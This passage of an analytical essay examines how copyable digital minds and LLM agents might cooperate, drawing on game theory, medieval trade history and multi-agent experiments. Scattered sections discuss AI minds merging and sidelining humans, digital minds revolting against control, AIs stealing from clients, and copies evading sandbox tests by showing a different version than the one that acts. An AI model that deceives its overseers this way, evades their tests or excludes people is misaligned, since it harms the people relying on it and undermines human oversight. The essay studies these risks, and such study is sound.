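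Millidge also thinks copying could remove the main limit on group size. A pharaoh who wanted more land had to send a general, who might then try to take the throne. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Minds might then join into much larger ones, as single cells once joined to form animals. Members that multiplied at the group's expense would resemble cancer, and the group would need ways to stop them.

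Growth like this could leave very few groups, or only one. Millidge suggested that even a single merged mind might have fairly good values, since other minds would join only if it offered something they cared about. A commenter on the published transcript pointed out that it might offer them very little. If a mind that wants paperclips has 99 per cent of the bargaining power and one that wants staples has 1 per cent, both may gain from a merger that is 99 per cent devoted to paperclips. By the same reasoning, a mind with nothing to offer would get no share.

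### Would the cooperation include everyone?

Other commenters accepted that machines might develop trust, alliances and even something like affection, but saw no reason for these to extend to humans. One compared such a society to a world of only corporations. In the commenter's view, corporations can have reputations and keep agreements, but a world without anyone to benefit from them would be dead.

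Another commenter objected that Millidge had confused cooperation with friendship. The commenter argued that someone who helps an ally out of self-interest will betray the ally when helping no longer serves that interest, and that an intelligent agent will notice the change quickly. Another asked how well humans, who cooperate with others of similar power, have treated other animals.

Millidge largely agreed. He replied that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but doesn't always, and that the resulting cooperation need not involve humans. He admitted in the talk that he had no good answers about what to do. He tentatively advised giving as many AIs as possible decent values, so that they could band together against the exceptions, and connecting human brains to computers so that people could take part.

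The historical cases support the objection more than the hopeful reading. The Mongols were loyal to each other but massacred outsiders, and villagers in the Congo could not make rubber companies treat them as equals. *Gradual Disempowerment* extends the point to institutions, arguing that economies and states have served people reliably only because they needed people to take part. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content.

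### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks the selection that gave people good norms is already failing. He uses "cultural drift" to mean change in norms that selection no longer keeps useful. He set out the argument in an April 2024 essay, and his index of related writing, *My Culture Posts*, lists 50 blog posts from January 2024 to February 2025.

Hanson distinguishes practices that one person or firm can change from norms and marks of status that a whole culture shares. An office can try new software on its own, but a couple who want six children will struggle in a society that arranges its housing, careers and schools around families with two. He argues that shared norms improve mainly when whole cultures compete, just as he thinks competition between species has mattered more than competition within them.

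*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with Hanson, quotes the reasons he thinks this competition has weakened:

- **There are fewer cultures.** Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and the elites of those countries now share much of a single world culture.
- **Cultures rarely die.** Wealth, health and peace protect badly adapted cultures from famine and conquest. The main remaining pressure is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.
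- **Change is fast.** The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with whether a society will last.

Hanson thinks selection among firms still works. Firms' cultures tend to decay as the firms age, but better-run firms replace them, so business practices keep improving. He cites falling fertility as his main evidence that the wider culture has gone wrong. He predicts that population and innovation will decline, and that the descendants of insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, will eventually replace today's dominant culture.

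### Would digital minds inherit the problem?

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (2024), Hanson asks whether AIs or emulations would escape drift. They would get their first norms from the human culture that made them. Selection would become much stronger, because at subsistence wages a badly run group could again succumb to poverty or war. Variety might fall as communication became cheaper, or rise if groups handled the change to digital life differently. He sees no reason for norms to drift more slowly than among people.

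He also worries that humans will control digital minds too tightly for them to form their own cultures. He argues that these minds would then keep drifting with the rest of civilisation until they revolted. Most people who work on AI safety presumably consider some of that control necessary, so the argument depends on how dangerous independent AI cultures would be.

Hanson was a little more optimistic in a later post, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*. People who don't want markets to govern schools or family life seem willing to let them govern much of the AI world, and he thinks market competition could be strong enough to end drift there. This might fail if people came to love AIs and gave them human protections, or feared them and forced them to follow human culture. In October 2026 Hanson was still looking for a remedy and warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people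 find ways to adapt "besides mass death and fragmentation".

### Objections to the drift argument

One objection is that Hanson describes selection working normally. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to his 2024 talk, points out that if the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, a better-adapted culture has won. Hanson's regrets about losing liberal values and innovation make sense only to someone who already values them. This objection seems right. It applies equally to emulations, since the norms that survive competition may not be the ones we would want.

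Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose theory Hanson builds on, doubt that a smaller population would stop innovation. In an interview quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, they argue that universities and other specialised institutions have made progress depend less on the number of people. Boyd would worry more about a population of 100,000. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economic research.

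Cultures can also change without dying. One reader of Hanson's blog noted that slavery went out of fashion although few people died. Boyd and Richerson's theory counts imitation and migration as ways that selection between cultures can happen, so the survival of most modern cultures doesn't prove that such selection has stopped. But Hanson's argument is stronger for norms that nobody can usefully adopt alone. Countries show little sign of copying their neighbours' trust, even though trusting countries tend to be richer.

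The hope that markets will solve the problem depends on what "adaptive" means. A commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* listed several possible meanings, including that a culture spreads, that its members have many children, or that an AI earns money for its owner. An AI culture could be adaptive in the last sense while harming everyone else. Another commenter thought the obvious adaptation for AI cultures would be to "cut us out of the loop altogether". Selection among human firms gives some grounds for this worry, since garages that passed polluting cars kept their customers. If markets selected the norms of emulation firms, they would probably favour honesty towards customers who could detect cheating, and neglect people who could not or who had no money to spend.

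A third commenter questioned whether markets could select among AI cultures independently, because successful cultures would change the markets that select them. Germany's dye makers did this when they lobbied for a patent law that suited them. Emulation firms that succeeded early could likewise influence the laws on copying, ownership and liability. In an economy that doubled every month, they might have only weeks to do so, but a law that protected them from later competitors could preserve their norms, good or bad, for much longer.

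## Reputation and punishment among minds that can be copied and edited

Emulations would need laws on copying and liability because copying weakens the usual ways people hold each other to promises. A human cheat has one recognisable body, a history she can't erase and, usually, years of future earnings to lose.

### How much future honesty needs

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also describes the game as an exchange between two people. Suppose two traders can each pay $1 to send goods worth $2 to the other. If both pay, each gains $1. If only one pays, she loses $1 and the other gains $2. Each trader is $1 better off keeping her money whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to pay in a single encounter.

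The prospect of meeting again can change this. Suppose that after each round the traders have a chance δ of another, and that neither pays the other again after being cheated. An honest pair can expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds, and each trader earns $1 per round. A cheat earns $2 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty therefore earns at least as much as cheating if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 1/2. The general condition is δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), where T is the payoff from cheating an honest partner, R is each trader's payoff when both are honest, and P is each trader's payoff when both cheat.

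| Chance of another round | Expected earnings from honesty | Earnings from cheating at once |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10 | $2 |
| 50% | $2 | $2 |
| 20% | $1.25 | $2 |

Traders can stay honest without meeting the same partner every time. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses these payoffs to model an online community whose members get a random partner each round and can look up everything that partner has done. If nobody can change names, everyone can stay honest as long as each member's chance of leaving after any round is at most 50 per cent.

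### Forking, deletion and forgetting

A copy that an employer makes for one afternoon's work will never deal with her customers again. Her δ is zero, so no threat to her own future can keep her honest. Customers would have to rely on her loyalty to her clan, or find somebody who will outlast her and who agrees to pay for any damage she does.

Forking makes it unclear who owes a debt. Suppose an emulation borrows $1,000 and then forks into ten copies. If only one copy inherits the debt, the borrower can leave it to a copy who owns nothing. If the copies split it, the lender has to pursue ten debtors for $100 each. The lender is safest if every copy owes the full amount until the debt is paid, but then a copy who has earned her own money can lose it because another copy spent the loan.

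Copies could also share a reputation or have separate ones. If their reputations are separate, an emulation with an excellent reputation can copy itself and let one copy cheat without damaging the reputations of the others. Suppose 100 copies share one reputation, and a copy who cheats gains $1 but costs the clan $100 in every later round. If she cares about the clan's total earnings, she will stay honest as long as the chance of another round is at least 1 in 101. But if all 100 copies cheat different customers in the same round, the gain is also 100 times as large, and the required chance returns to 1 in 2. A shared reputation therefore protects customers much better from one cheating copy than from a clan whose copies all cheat at once.

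An emulation who cheats and then deletes the memory can sincerely deny having cheated. Questioning her would reveal nothing, and she would feel no guilt that might give her away. Restoring a backup goes further, because if a firm cheats a customer through its salesman on Tuesday and then restores him from Monday's backup, the restored salesman has never cheated anyone. In both cases, other people can still record the cheating, but only if they noticed it.

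Computer scientists study forgetful agents as players in games of imperfect recall. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that designers often have good reasons to make AI agents forget. For example, a driving assistant may have to judge a driver's skill without being allowed to store information about her. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) adds that designers know exactly what such an agent will remember, whereas human forgetting is hard to predict.

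Forgetting can make an agent more trustworthy. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) describes an investment bot that offers a free trial before it handles real money. A bot with a good memory can behave well during the trial and steal afterwards, so a sensible customer won't hire it. A bot that can't remember whether the trial is over risks exposing itself whenever it tries to steal.

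Whether this keeps the bot honest depends on the payoffs. Suppose stealing brings $100 and honest service brings $60. If the bot tries to steal with probability p each time, its expected payoff in dollars is 60(1 − p)² + 100p(1 − p), which is highest when p is zero. If honest service brought only $30, the bot would do best by trying to steal about 29 per cent of the time.

An employer who restores an emulation to the same saved state before every job puts her in a similar position, because she can't tell a test from real work. Shulman's loyalty tests depend on this. But forgetting doesn't always make agents easier to predict. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) shows that games with forgetful players may have no equilibrium in the usual kind of strategy, so at least one player always has a reason to change strategy.

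### New names and false crowds

People online can shed a bad reputation by opening a new account, so communities have reason to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones. Friedman and Resnick quote a report about an online support group for parents of premature babies. After members discovered that a girl had deceived them for months, they arranged for a coordinator to check that people really were parents of premature babies. The suspicion put off some newcomers.

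In Friedman and Resnick's model, a community can sustain a good deal of cooperation if newcomers let established members cheat them at first. If a tenth of members leave each round, established members have to cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their encounters to make changing names unprofitable. The community then earns about 5 per cent less than it would under full cooperation.

The loss is α / (2 − α), where α is the share of members who leave each round. It rises from 0.5 per cent when 1 per cent of members leave to 11 per cent when 20 per cent do. Friedman and Resnick prove that if α is below 0.3, no other arrangement does much better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. In an economy full of short-lived copies, α could easily be higher than 0.3.

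Entry fees are an alternative, but a fee large enough to deter rich cheats may exclude honest poor people. This would be a serious problem for emulations earning subsistence wages. Friedman and Resnick prefer to have a trusted intermediary issue each person one permanent pseudonym per community. Encryption would prevent even the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Ford and Strauss, who also blame disposable identities rather than anonymity, suggest enforcing the limit of one pseudonym per person at parties that people attend in person.

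These schemes require somebody to count people. If an emulation and her 99 copies share one pseudonym, they all share a record. If each gets her own, the group can get a pseudonym with no record whenever it likes by making another copy.

One agent can also pose as a crowd. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, shows that a computer network can't reliably prevent this without a central authority, except under unrealistic conditions. His argument has four parts:

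1. The network can ask each supposed participant to do something costly, such as solve a hard puzzle. But an agent with ten times the minimum computing power can then pass as ten participants.
2. The network has to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise one agent can pass the test under one name, then use the same computer to pass it under another, and so on without limit.
3. If existing participants can vouch for new ones, a large enough group of false participants can vouch for any number of others.
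4. Participants who vouch for others also have to coordinate when they test them, or one agent can get different groups to vouch for different names.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* classifies 90 papers, about half of which either recommend certification by an authority or offer no solution.

Certification would help less with emulations. Douceur's false identities all belong to one agent, but a thousand copies of an emulation would be separate minds, and an honest authority could certify each of them. If the copies had agreed on everything in advance, they could still outvote everyone else or write a thousand favorable reviews of their own firm.

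### Programs that read one another

Copying also makes new kinds of trust possible. A customer who has a copy of an emulation can test the copy before hiring the original, which nobody can do with a human stranger. Two agents that can read each other's code can cooperate even if they will never meet again.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analysed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program to play for her. Each program can read the other before choosing. Suppose both traders submit this program:

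> If the other program is identical to this one, pay. Otherwise, don't pay.

The programs match, so both pay and each trader earns $1. If one trader submits a different program, the other's program doesn't pay her, and she earns nothing at best. Neither trader can gain by switching, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

He proved that similar programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could guarantee herself if the others did their worst. Some of these outcomes are unfair. For example, one trader might always pay while the other pays only 60 per cent of the time. The first would earn an average of $0.20 and the second $1.40, but the first would still accept this if the alternative was nothing. Transparency, like punishment, can therefore stabilise bad arrangements as well as good ones.

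The identical-program rule is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a single comment to one program, which doesn't change how it runs, would make the two programs stop cooperating. Copies of one emulation would match exactly when forked, but they would fail the test as soon as their experiences differed.

Programs can exploit looser rules. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

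*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical logic to build programs that can cooperate without being identical. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and never cooperates with one that defects. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers have formalised this approach in the proof language Lean 4, with software that automatically writes the proofs for pairs of programs. But proving what a large neural network will do may be impossible in practice, and would probably be at least as hard for an emulated brain.

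Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simpler program that runs its opponent instead of proving anything about it:

1. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it pays without checking.
2. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and does whatever that program does.

If both traders submit this program, each simulation usually starts another one inside it. The chain ends when one of them pays without checking, after 19 simulations on average, and every program above it then copies that choice. Each trader earns $1. A trader who submitted a program that never pays would earn only 10 cents on average against this one. Oesterheld's later paper, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), shows that this program also cooperates with programs that rely on proofs, so the traders don't have to agree on a method beforehand.

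With three players, the chain of simulations can grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain that if each program simulates two others 95 per cent of the time, every simulation starts an average of 1.9 new ones. Simulating one opponent chosen at random doesn't always help, because a player who sees another defect may not know whether that player defected first or was punishing someone else. They solved the problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. They also proved that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

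All these results assume that the program a player reads is the one that will act. An emulation could publish the saved state of an honest copy and send a different copy to the meeting. Simulating an emulation might also create a conscious person, so agreeing on a $1 trade could mean creating and deleting 19 people.

### When one side can simulate the other

Often only one side can inspect the other. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is considering letting a company's AI manage her $100,000 in savings. Honest management would earn a profit of $50,000, which she and the company would split. But the company could instruct the AI to steal all $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do.

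Simulation makes cooperation possible here, but doesn't eliminate cheating. If the company were always honest, Alice would save the $7,000 cost of checking and trust it blindly, and the company would then want to steal. In the cooperative equilibrium, the company cheats 7 per cent of the time, the rate at which Alice's expected loss from trusting blindly equals the cost of checking. She checks five times out of six. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. If checking cost $1,000, Alice would check just as often, but the company would cheat only 1 per cent of the time.

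There is also an equilibrium in which she expects the company to cheat and walks away. In other games, simulation can make things worse. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, only the side that simulates benefits. For example, a rival who had stolen a copy of an emulation could rehearse a negotiation with the copy a thousand times, which would put the original at a great disadvantage. Simulation can also harm both sides if their cooperation depends on privacy.

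The benefit can also disappear if the simulated agent makes random choices that nobody can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar game in which Alice gains $20,000 if Bob's robot is honest and loses $100,000 if it steals. Here a simulation reveals only how likely the robot is to be honest. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she will trust any robot that is honest more than about 83 per cent of the time. Bob therefore has no reason to make the robot more honest than that, which leaves Alice too little profit to cover the cost of the simulation, so she walks away.

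Giving Alice the option to trust the robot with less can restore some of the benefit. This option has smaller gains and losses, and she will choose it over full trust unless the robot is honest at least 88 per cent of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he has a reason to meet the higher standard. A customer could likewise give an unfamiliar emulation a small job first.

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) propose a setup in which two agents watch a simulation of their encounter before they act. The simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on, with a small chance each time that the chain stops. No agent can tell whether she is real, so she has reason to cooperate in case the real players are watching her. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to an indefinitely repeated game, where the chance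 of a further simulation corresponds to δ, the chance of another round. It also allows the same bad equilibria, including ones in which one agent extorts the other.

The simulated agents must not be able to tell that they are in a simulation. Kovarik and his co-authors think it is easy to hide the simulation from a program that only decides how much to donate to charity, but much harder to hide it from an agent that can look around its owner's bank account. An emulation who had lived in the outside world might notice many small mistakes in it.

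### Merchants who answered for one another

If an individual copy has too little to lose, customers could hold her whole clan responsible. The economic historian Avner Greif has described two medieval arrangements of this general kind.

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean who relied on agents in distant ports to sell their goods. Greif argued that they hired agents only from within their own group and wrote to each other when an agent cheated. No member would then employ the cheat, so an agent who stole from one merchant risked his whole career.

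Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reviewed the evidence in 2012 and found no clear example of such a coalition. They pointed out that the Maghribis used courts and did business with outsiders. Greif replied that many of the court cases they cited had nothing to do with overseas trade, where he thought the law played only a marginal role. The historian Jessica Goldberg, who studied the same merchants' letters, found that they relied on both reputation and legal institutions. The traders clearly cared about their reputations, but their case is weak evidence that a closed group can enforce honesty without courts.

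Greif's other case involved collective liability in a stricter sense. If a Florentine merchant failed to repay a debt in London, a London court could seize the goods of other Florentines there and hold them until Florence compensated the lender. This gave Florence a reason to make the debtor pay. Lenders could therefore deal with strangers if they knew which town the strangers came from.

Historians dispute how much trade depended on this system. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that public authorities, rather than merchant communities, enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs, which were international markets in medieval France. Greif himself thinks the system declined because trade grew. Larger towns made it easier for people to lie about where they came from, and rich merchants with good reputations of their own no longer wanted to pay other people's debts.

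### Could a clan pay for its copies?

A clan seems well suited to bear the liability that Hanson expects the law to impose on it, because it could test or inspect a copy before sending her out.

However, the clan must be able to pay. If a copy causes $10 million of damage, each member of a million-member clan owes $10, but each member of a ten-member clan owes $1 million. Emulations on subsistence wages would have few savings. Customers might therefore demand a deposit or insurance in advance, which would exclude small clans.

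Greif's explanation for the decline of community liability suggests two further problems. A clan could edit a copy heavily, send her out to cheat and then deny that she was a member. The law would have to decide how much editing ends the relationship, or make whoever created her liable regardless. The most trusted copies might also want to leave the clan to avoid paying for the others.

### Is it fair to punish a fork?

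Making a clan pay compensation is easier to justify than punishing its members, because punishment normally requires guilt, while people already pay through insurance for accidents they didn't cause. The table compares several copies a court might consider punishing for a theft.

| Copy | Did she decide to steal? | Does she remember the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Forked from the thief a year before the plan | No | No |
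| Forked after the plan but before the theft | Yes | No, only the plan |
| Forked after the theft | Yes | Yes |
| The thief, after deleting the memory | Yes | No |
| Restored from a backup older than the plan | No | No |

John Locke argued in 1694 that people are responsible only for acts they can be conscious of. He thought that punishing someone for anything else would be like punishing one twin for what the other had done. This rule would protect an emulation from punishment for a crime its copy committed a year after they forked, but it would also excuse a thief who had deleted her memory of the theft. Locke accepted that courts punish drunk people for acts they don't remember, because a court can't tell real ignorance from pretence. A court might be able to tell the difference in an emulation by examining its software.

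Under modern law, a person who forgets committing a crime is still guilty of it. In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the United States Supreme Court held that a state may execute a prisoner who can't remember his crime, as long as he can understand why the state wants to punish him. Madison had lost his memory through strokes and dementia. A thief who deliberately deleted her memory of a theft would have a weaker claim to mercy, since she would also have destroyed evidence.

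It seems fairer to judge a copy by when she formed the intention than by what she remembers. A copy who helped plan the theft and then stayed home is much like a human conspirator. A copy who forked a year earlier has the thief's character and might have done the same in her place, but we don't punish people for crimes they might have committed.

Punishing only the guilty may not deter everyone. Members of Shulman's superorganisms would accept deletion as part of ordinary work, so a court that deleted a guilty copy would hardly deter the others. Collective punishment might deter such a group, but it would punish innocent copies too.

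Backups make punishment harder. If the thief deletes herself and her clan restores a version from before the theft was planned, the restored copy is as innocent as the one who forked a year earlier. But if nobody is penalized, any clan with a backup can steal without risk. A court could avoid this by making the clan return the money and pay a fine, without treating the restored copy as guilty.

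## Experiments with populations of AI agents

Nobody can yet run a market of emulations to test whether clans would pay their fines, but researchers can run markets and games with language-model agents, programs that use a model such as GPT or Claude to choose what to do. These agents are the only systems at all like minds that people can copy, select and rerun at will. A researcher can start the same society ten times, change one rule and see which agents survive.

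These experiments are still weak evidence about emulations. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a lot about well-known cooperation games, so agents that cooperate may only be reproducing what people have written. The games are simple, and the points can't be exchanged for anything. The agents also aren't copies of any person. In most of these experiments, each generation passes on a prompt containing a few sentences of instructions, while the underlying model stays the same.

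### Selection among individual agents

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment of this kind. Twelve agents started with 10 units each. In every round, half of them could give units to a partner, who received double the amount given. No two agents met twice, but donors could see how much their partner had last given to another agent. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived into the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each society ran for ten generations, and all its agents used the same model.

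Average wealth, which rises when agents give more, increased over the generations among agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Among agents running Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in several runs and then fell sharply.

Selection here acted on individuals. The threat of individual elimination did not raise contributions among Eckel and colleagues' students, but here selection could favour generosity because donors knew something about their partners' records. Survivors had given more than eliminated agents in six generations of the best Claude run, but in only two of the best GPT-4o run.

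Even with Claude agents, only three of the five societies became generous. In the first generation, donors in those three gave an average of 50 to 54 per cent of what they had, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Similar groups had settled on different norms, as equilibrium selection requires. But the experiment kept the societies apart, so the generous ones could not displace the others.

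In another version, donors could spend some of their wealth to destroy twice as much of their partner's. Gemini agents did this in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer than without the option, while Claude agents almost never did it and ended up somewhat richer. Human groups also do best when they can punish but seldom need to. However, each model had only five runs, so Claude's improvement could be due to chance.

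The trends in cooperation might come from biases in transmission rather than from selection. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents wrote less generous ones. Nettle argues that such biases can also shape human culture.

### A control without selection

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added a control to address this problem in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved hard arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. Nobody told the agents the payment rules or whether their answers were right, so they could not base their plans on how the market worked.

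In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the other, agents lost nothing for mistakes but paid one unit per token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. In the control, two randomly chosen agents disappeared each round, and descendants of randomly chosen survivors replaced them.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
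|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309, 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310, 383 |

The change in accuracy without selection was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone could account for about half of the improvement in the market with fines. Rewording can't account for the collapse in the other market, where accuracy moved in the opposite direction. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right, so the charge for tokens in that market eliminated them, and late prompts there included the line "Silence is mandatory".

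The New York garages that passed dirty cars had a reason to cheat, but these agents had no information that bad work was rewarded. An emulation firm could become careless in the same way if its customers compared prices but rarely checked the work.

Selection also removed variety quickly. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, every agent left at the end descended from one founder. This never happened in the control. If emulation firms copied their most profitable workers as freely, the differences that selection depends on might disappear within a few rounds of copying.

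### Group size and the number of groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cooperation survives when people copy whoever is doing best. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies meant to serve either the group's welfare or the player's own, then turned them into computer code. People could read this code before using it, but the strategies could not read each other's code, which ruled out program equilibrium.

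In the simulation, 512 users each chose a model and an attitude, collective or selfish. They played in random groups of 4 or 64 and tended to copy users who had earned more. The games were a public goods game, a game in which half the group had to contribute to avert a disaster, and a game about a shared resource that regrew if players took little. The table shows the averages after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0 per cent for the worst possible total earnings to 100 per cent for the best.

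| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably rescued cooperation in the small groups. If half the population is cooperative, 1 in 16 random groups of four will be entirely cooperative, but a random group of 64 almost never will be. F_ST is about 1 divided by group size when groups are random. To spread, a costly trait therefore needs to give the group an advantage of more than 3 times its cost in groups of 4, and more than 63 times in groups of 64.

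But this can't be the whole explanation. In their public goods game, full cooperation gains each player one unit per round, and a free rider earns one unit more than the contributors in the same group, so the ratio of the two gains is only 1. Players that always contributed would lose out even in groups of four. Many of the collective strategies contributed only while enough others did, which limited what free riders could take from them. As in Efferson and colleagues' simulations, repeated interactions and differences between groups probably worked together.

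The number of groups matters as well as their size. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to collect 120 between them. If they failed, all six lost whatever they had kept, with a probability that the researchers varied. An equal share of the target is 20 units, so reaching it benefits the group only if the risk of losing the rest is above 50 per cent.

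Huynh and colleagues used the earnings of five models to simulate which would spread by imitation. When the population was a single group of six, Qwen3-235B, which often skipped its last payment, spread most. The player that contributes least ends up richest in its group, and there were no other groups to compare it with. At a 90 per cent risk of disaster, groups under this kind of selection reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when the model was chosen at random.

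When 30 agents mixed in random groups of six, selection still favoured Qwen at low risk, but at moderate and high risk it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its share. This change occurred with as few as seven or eight agents. The results support the expectation that a single surviving group, or a single superorganism with no rivals, would do little to restrain the free riders inside it.

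Luis Celiktemel and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026). As Huynh and colleagues summarise it, prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals, but remained prosocial when it acted on groups. This matches what Eckel and colleagues found with students, but the students were anticipating a threat. The prompts changed over generations, which is closer to what cultural group selection theory describes.

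### Rival teams

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, adapted the human experiment on repeated interaction and group competition. Six agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under three conditions. In the first, there were no teams. In the second, the agents were split into two teams of three and played only against the rival team. In the third, the two teams competed, but each agent played against everyone, including its teammates. The table shows how often agents running on three small models cooperated.

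| Model | Repeated play without teams | Only against the rival team | Against everyone, with rival teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most when both mechanisms operated, mainly because teammates cooperated with each other. They also treated insiders better than outsiders, as the villagers in Papua New Guinea did. Cogito didn't fit the pattern, and it did worst on questions about how the game worked.

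The instructions may explain much of this. Agents in the last condition had to maximise their team's score as well as their own. Two team-mates earned their team 6 points if both cooperated but only 5 if one exploited the other, so cooperating with a team-mate was a straightforward way to follow the instructions. The agents also cooperated more with partners they couldn't identify, but two of an agent's five possible partners were team-mates, so the instructions may have influenced those choices too. Nothing evolved in this experiment, so it shows how agents respond to a shared goal rather than how competition between groups creates one.

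### Copying, voting and gossip

In Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, agents fished from a shared lake without a formula linking fishing to long-run results. They could see how others were doing, punish them at some loss to themselves, and vote each round on a rule for everyone. The researchers removed the voting, the information about successful peers, or both, and measured how long each society lasted before its fish ran out or an agent starved.

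Societies whose agents could neither vote nor imitate lasted 16 rounds on average. Those with only imitation lasted 18, and those with only voting lasted 27. The average for all four versions was 21, which implies that societies with both voting and imitation lasted about 23. When agents started out selfish, societies with only voting lasted 38 rounds.

Agents who copied successful neighbours could end up copying whoever had overfished most recently, as the players in Burton-Chellew and colleagues' experiments copied selfish high earners. The success of voting favours the bargaining explanation of human cooperation, because these agents, like the fishermen of Alanya, agreed on rules without competing against another society.

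Gossip is another way to enforce a norm without competition between groups. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, paired self-interested agents who would never meet again and let each recipient send the whole community a message about the donor. In theory, gossip can sustain cooperation if the agents value the future enough, and the threshold is the same as for two traders who expect to meet again.

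Across eight models, gossip increased cooperation and led agents to shun those that kept cheating. The agents could discount false gossip by comparing it with their own experience. Zhu and colleagues found that models built for step-by-step reasoning cooperated when a good reputation benefited them and withheld help when it didn't, while ordinary chat models often helped even when they gained nothing. If more capable minds are more sensitive to incentives, their good conduct will depend more on institutions that reward it.

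Gossip can deter cheating only if cheats keep the same identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses this problem in markets of AI agents and concludes that financial penalties can change an agent's incentives where reputation alone fails. This supports the idea of requiring a deposit from a clan.

### Favouring one's own group

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) studied parochial cooperation in 15 OpenAI and 3 Claude models. A typical society had eight agents split into two groups with meaningless names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between an insider and an outsider. It then made further choices that differed in one respect at a time.

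When agents lost nothing by giving, the models that responded to the group name alone gave insiders about 6 points more than outsiders. When agents could keep the points for themselves, this gap fell to about 2. Experience mattered more in this case. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, having watched ten rounds of play added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism, including towards strangers with the same group name.

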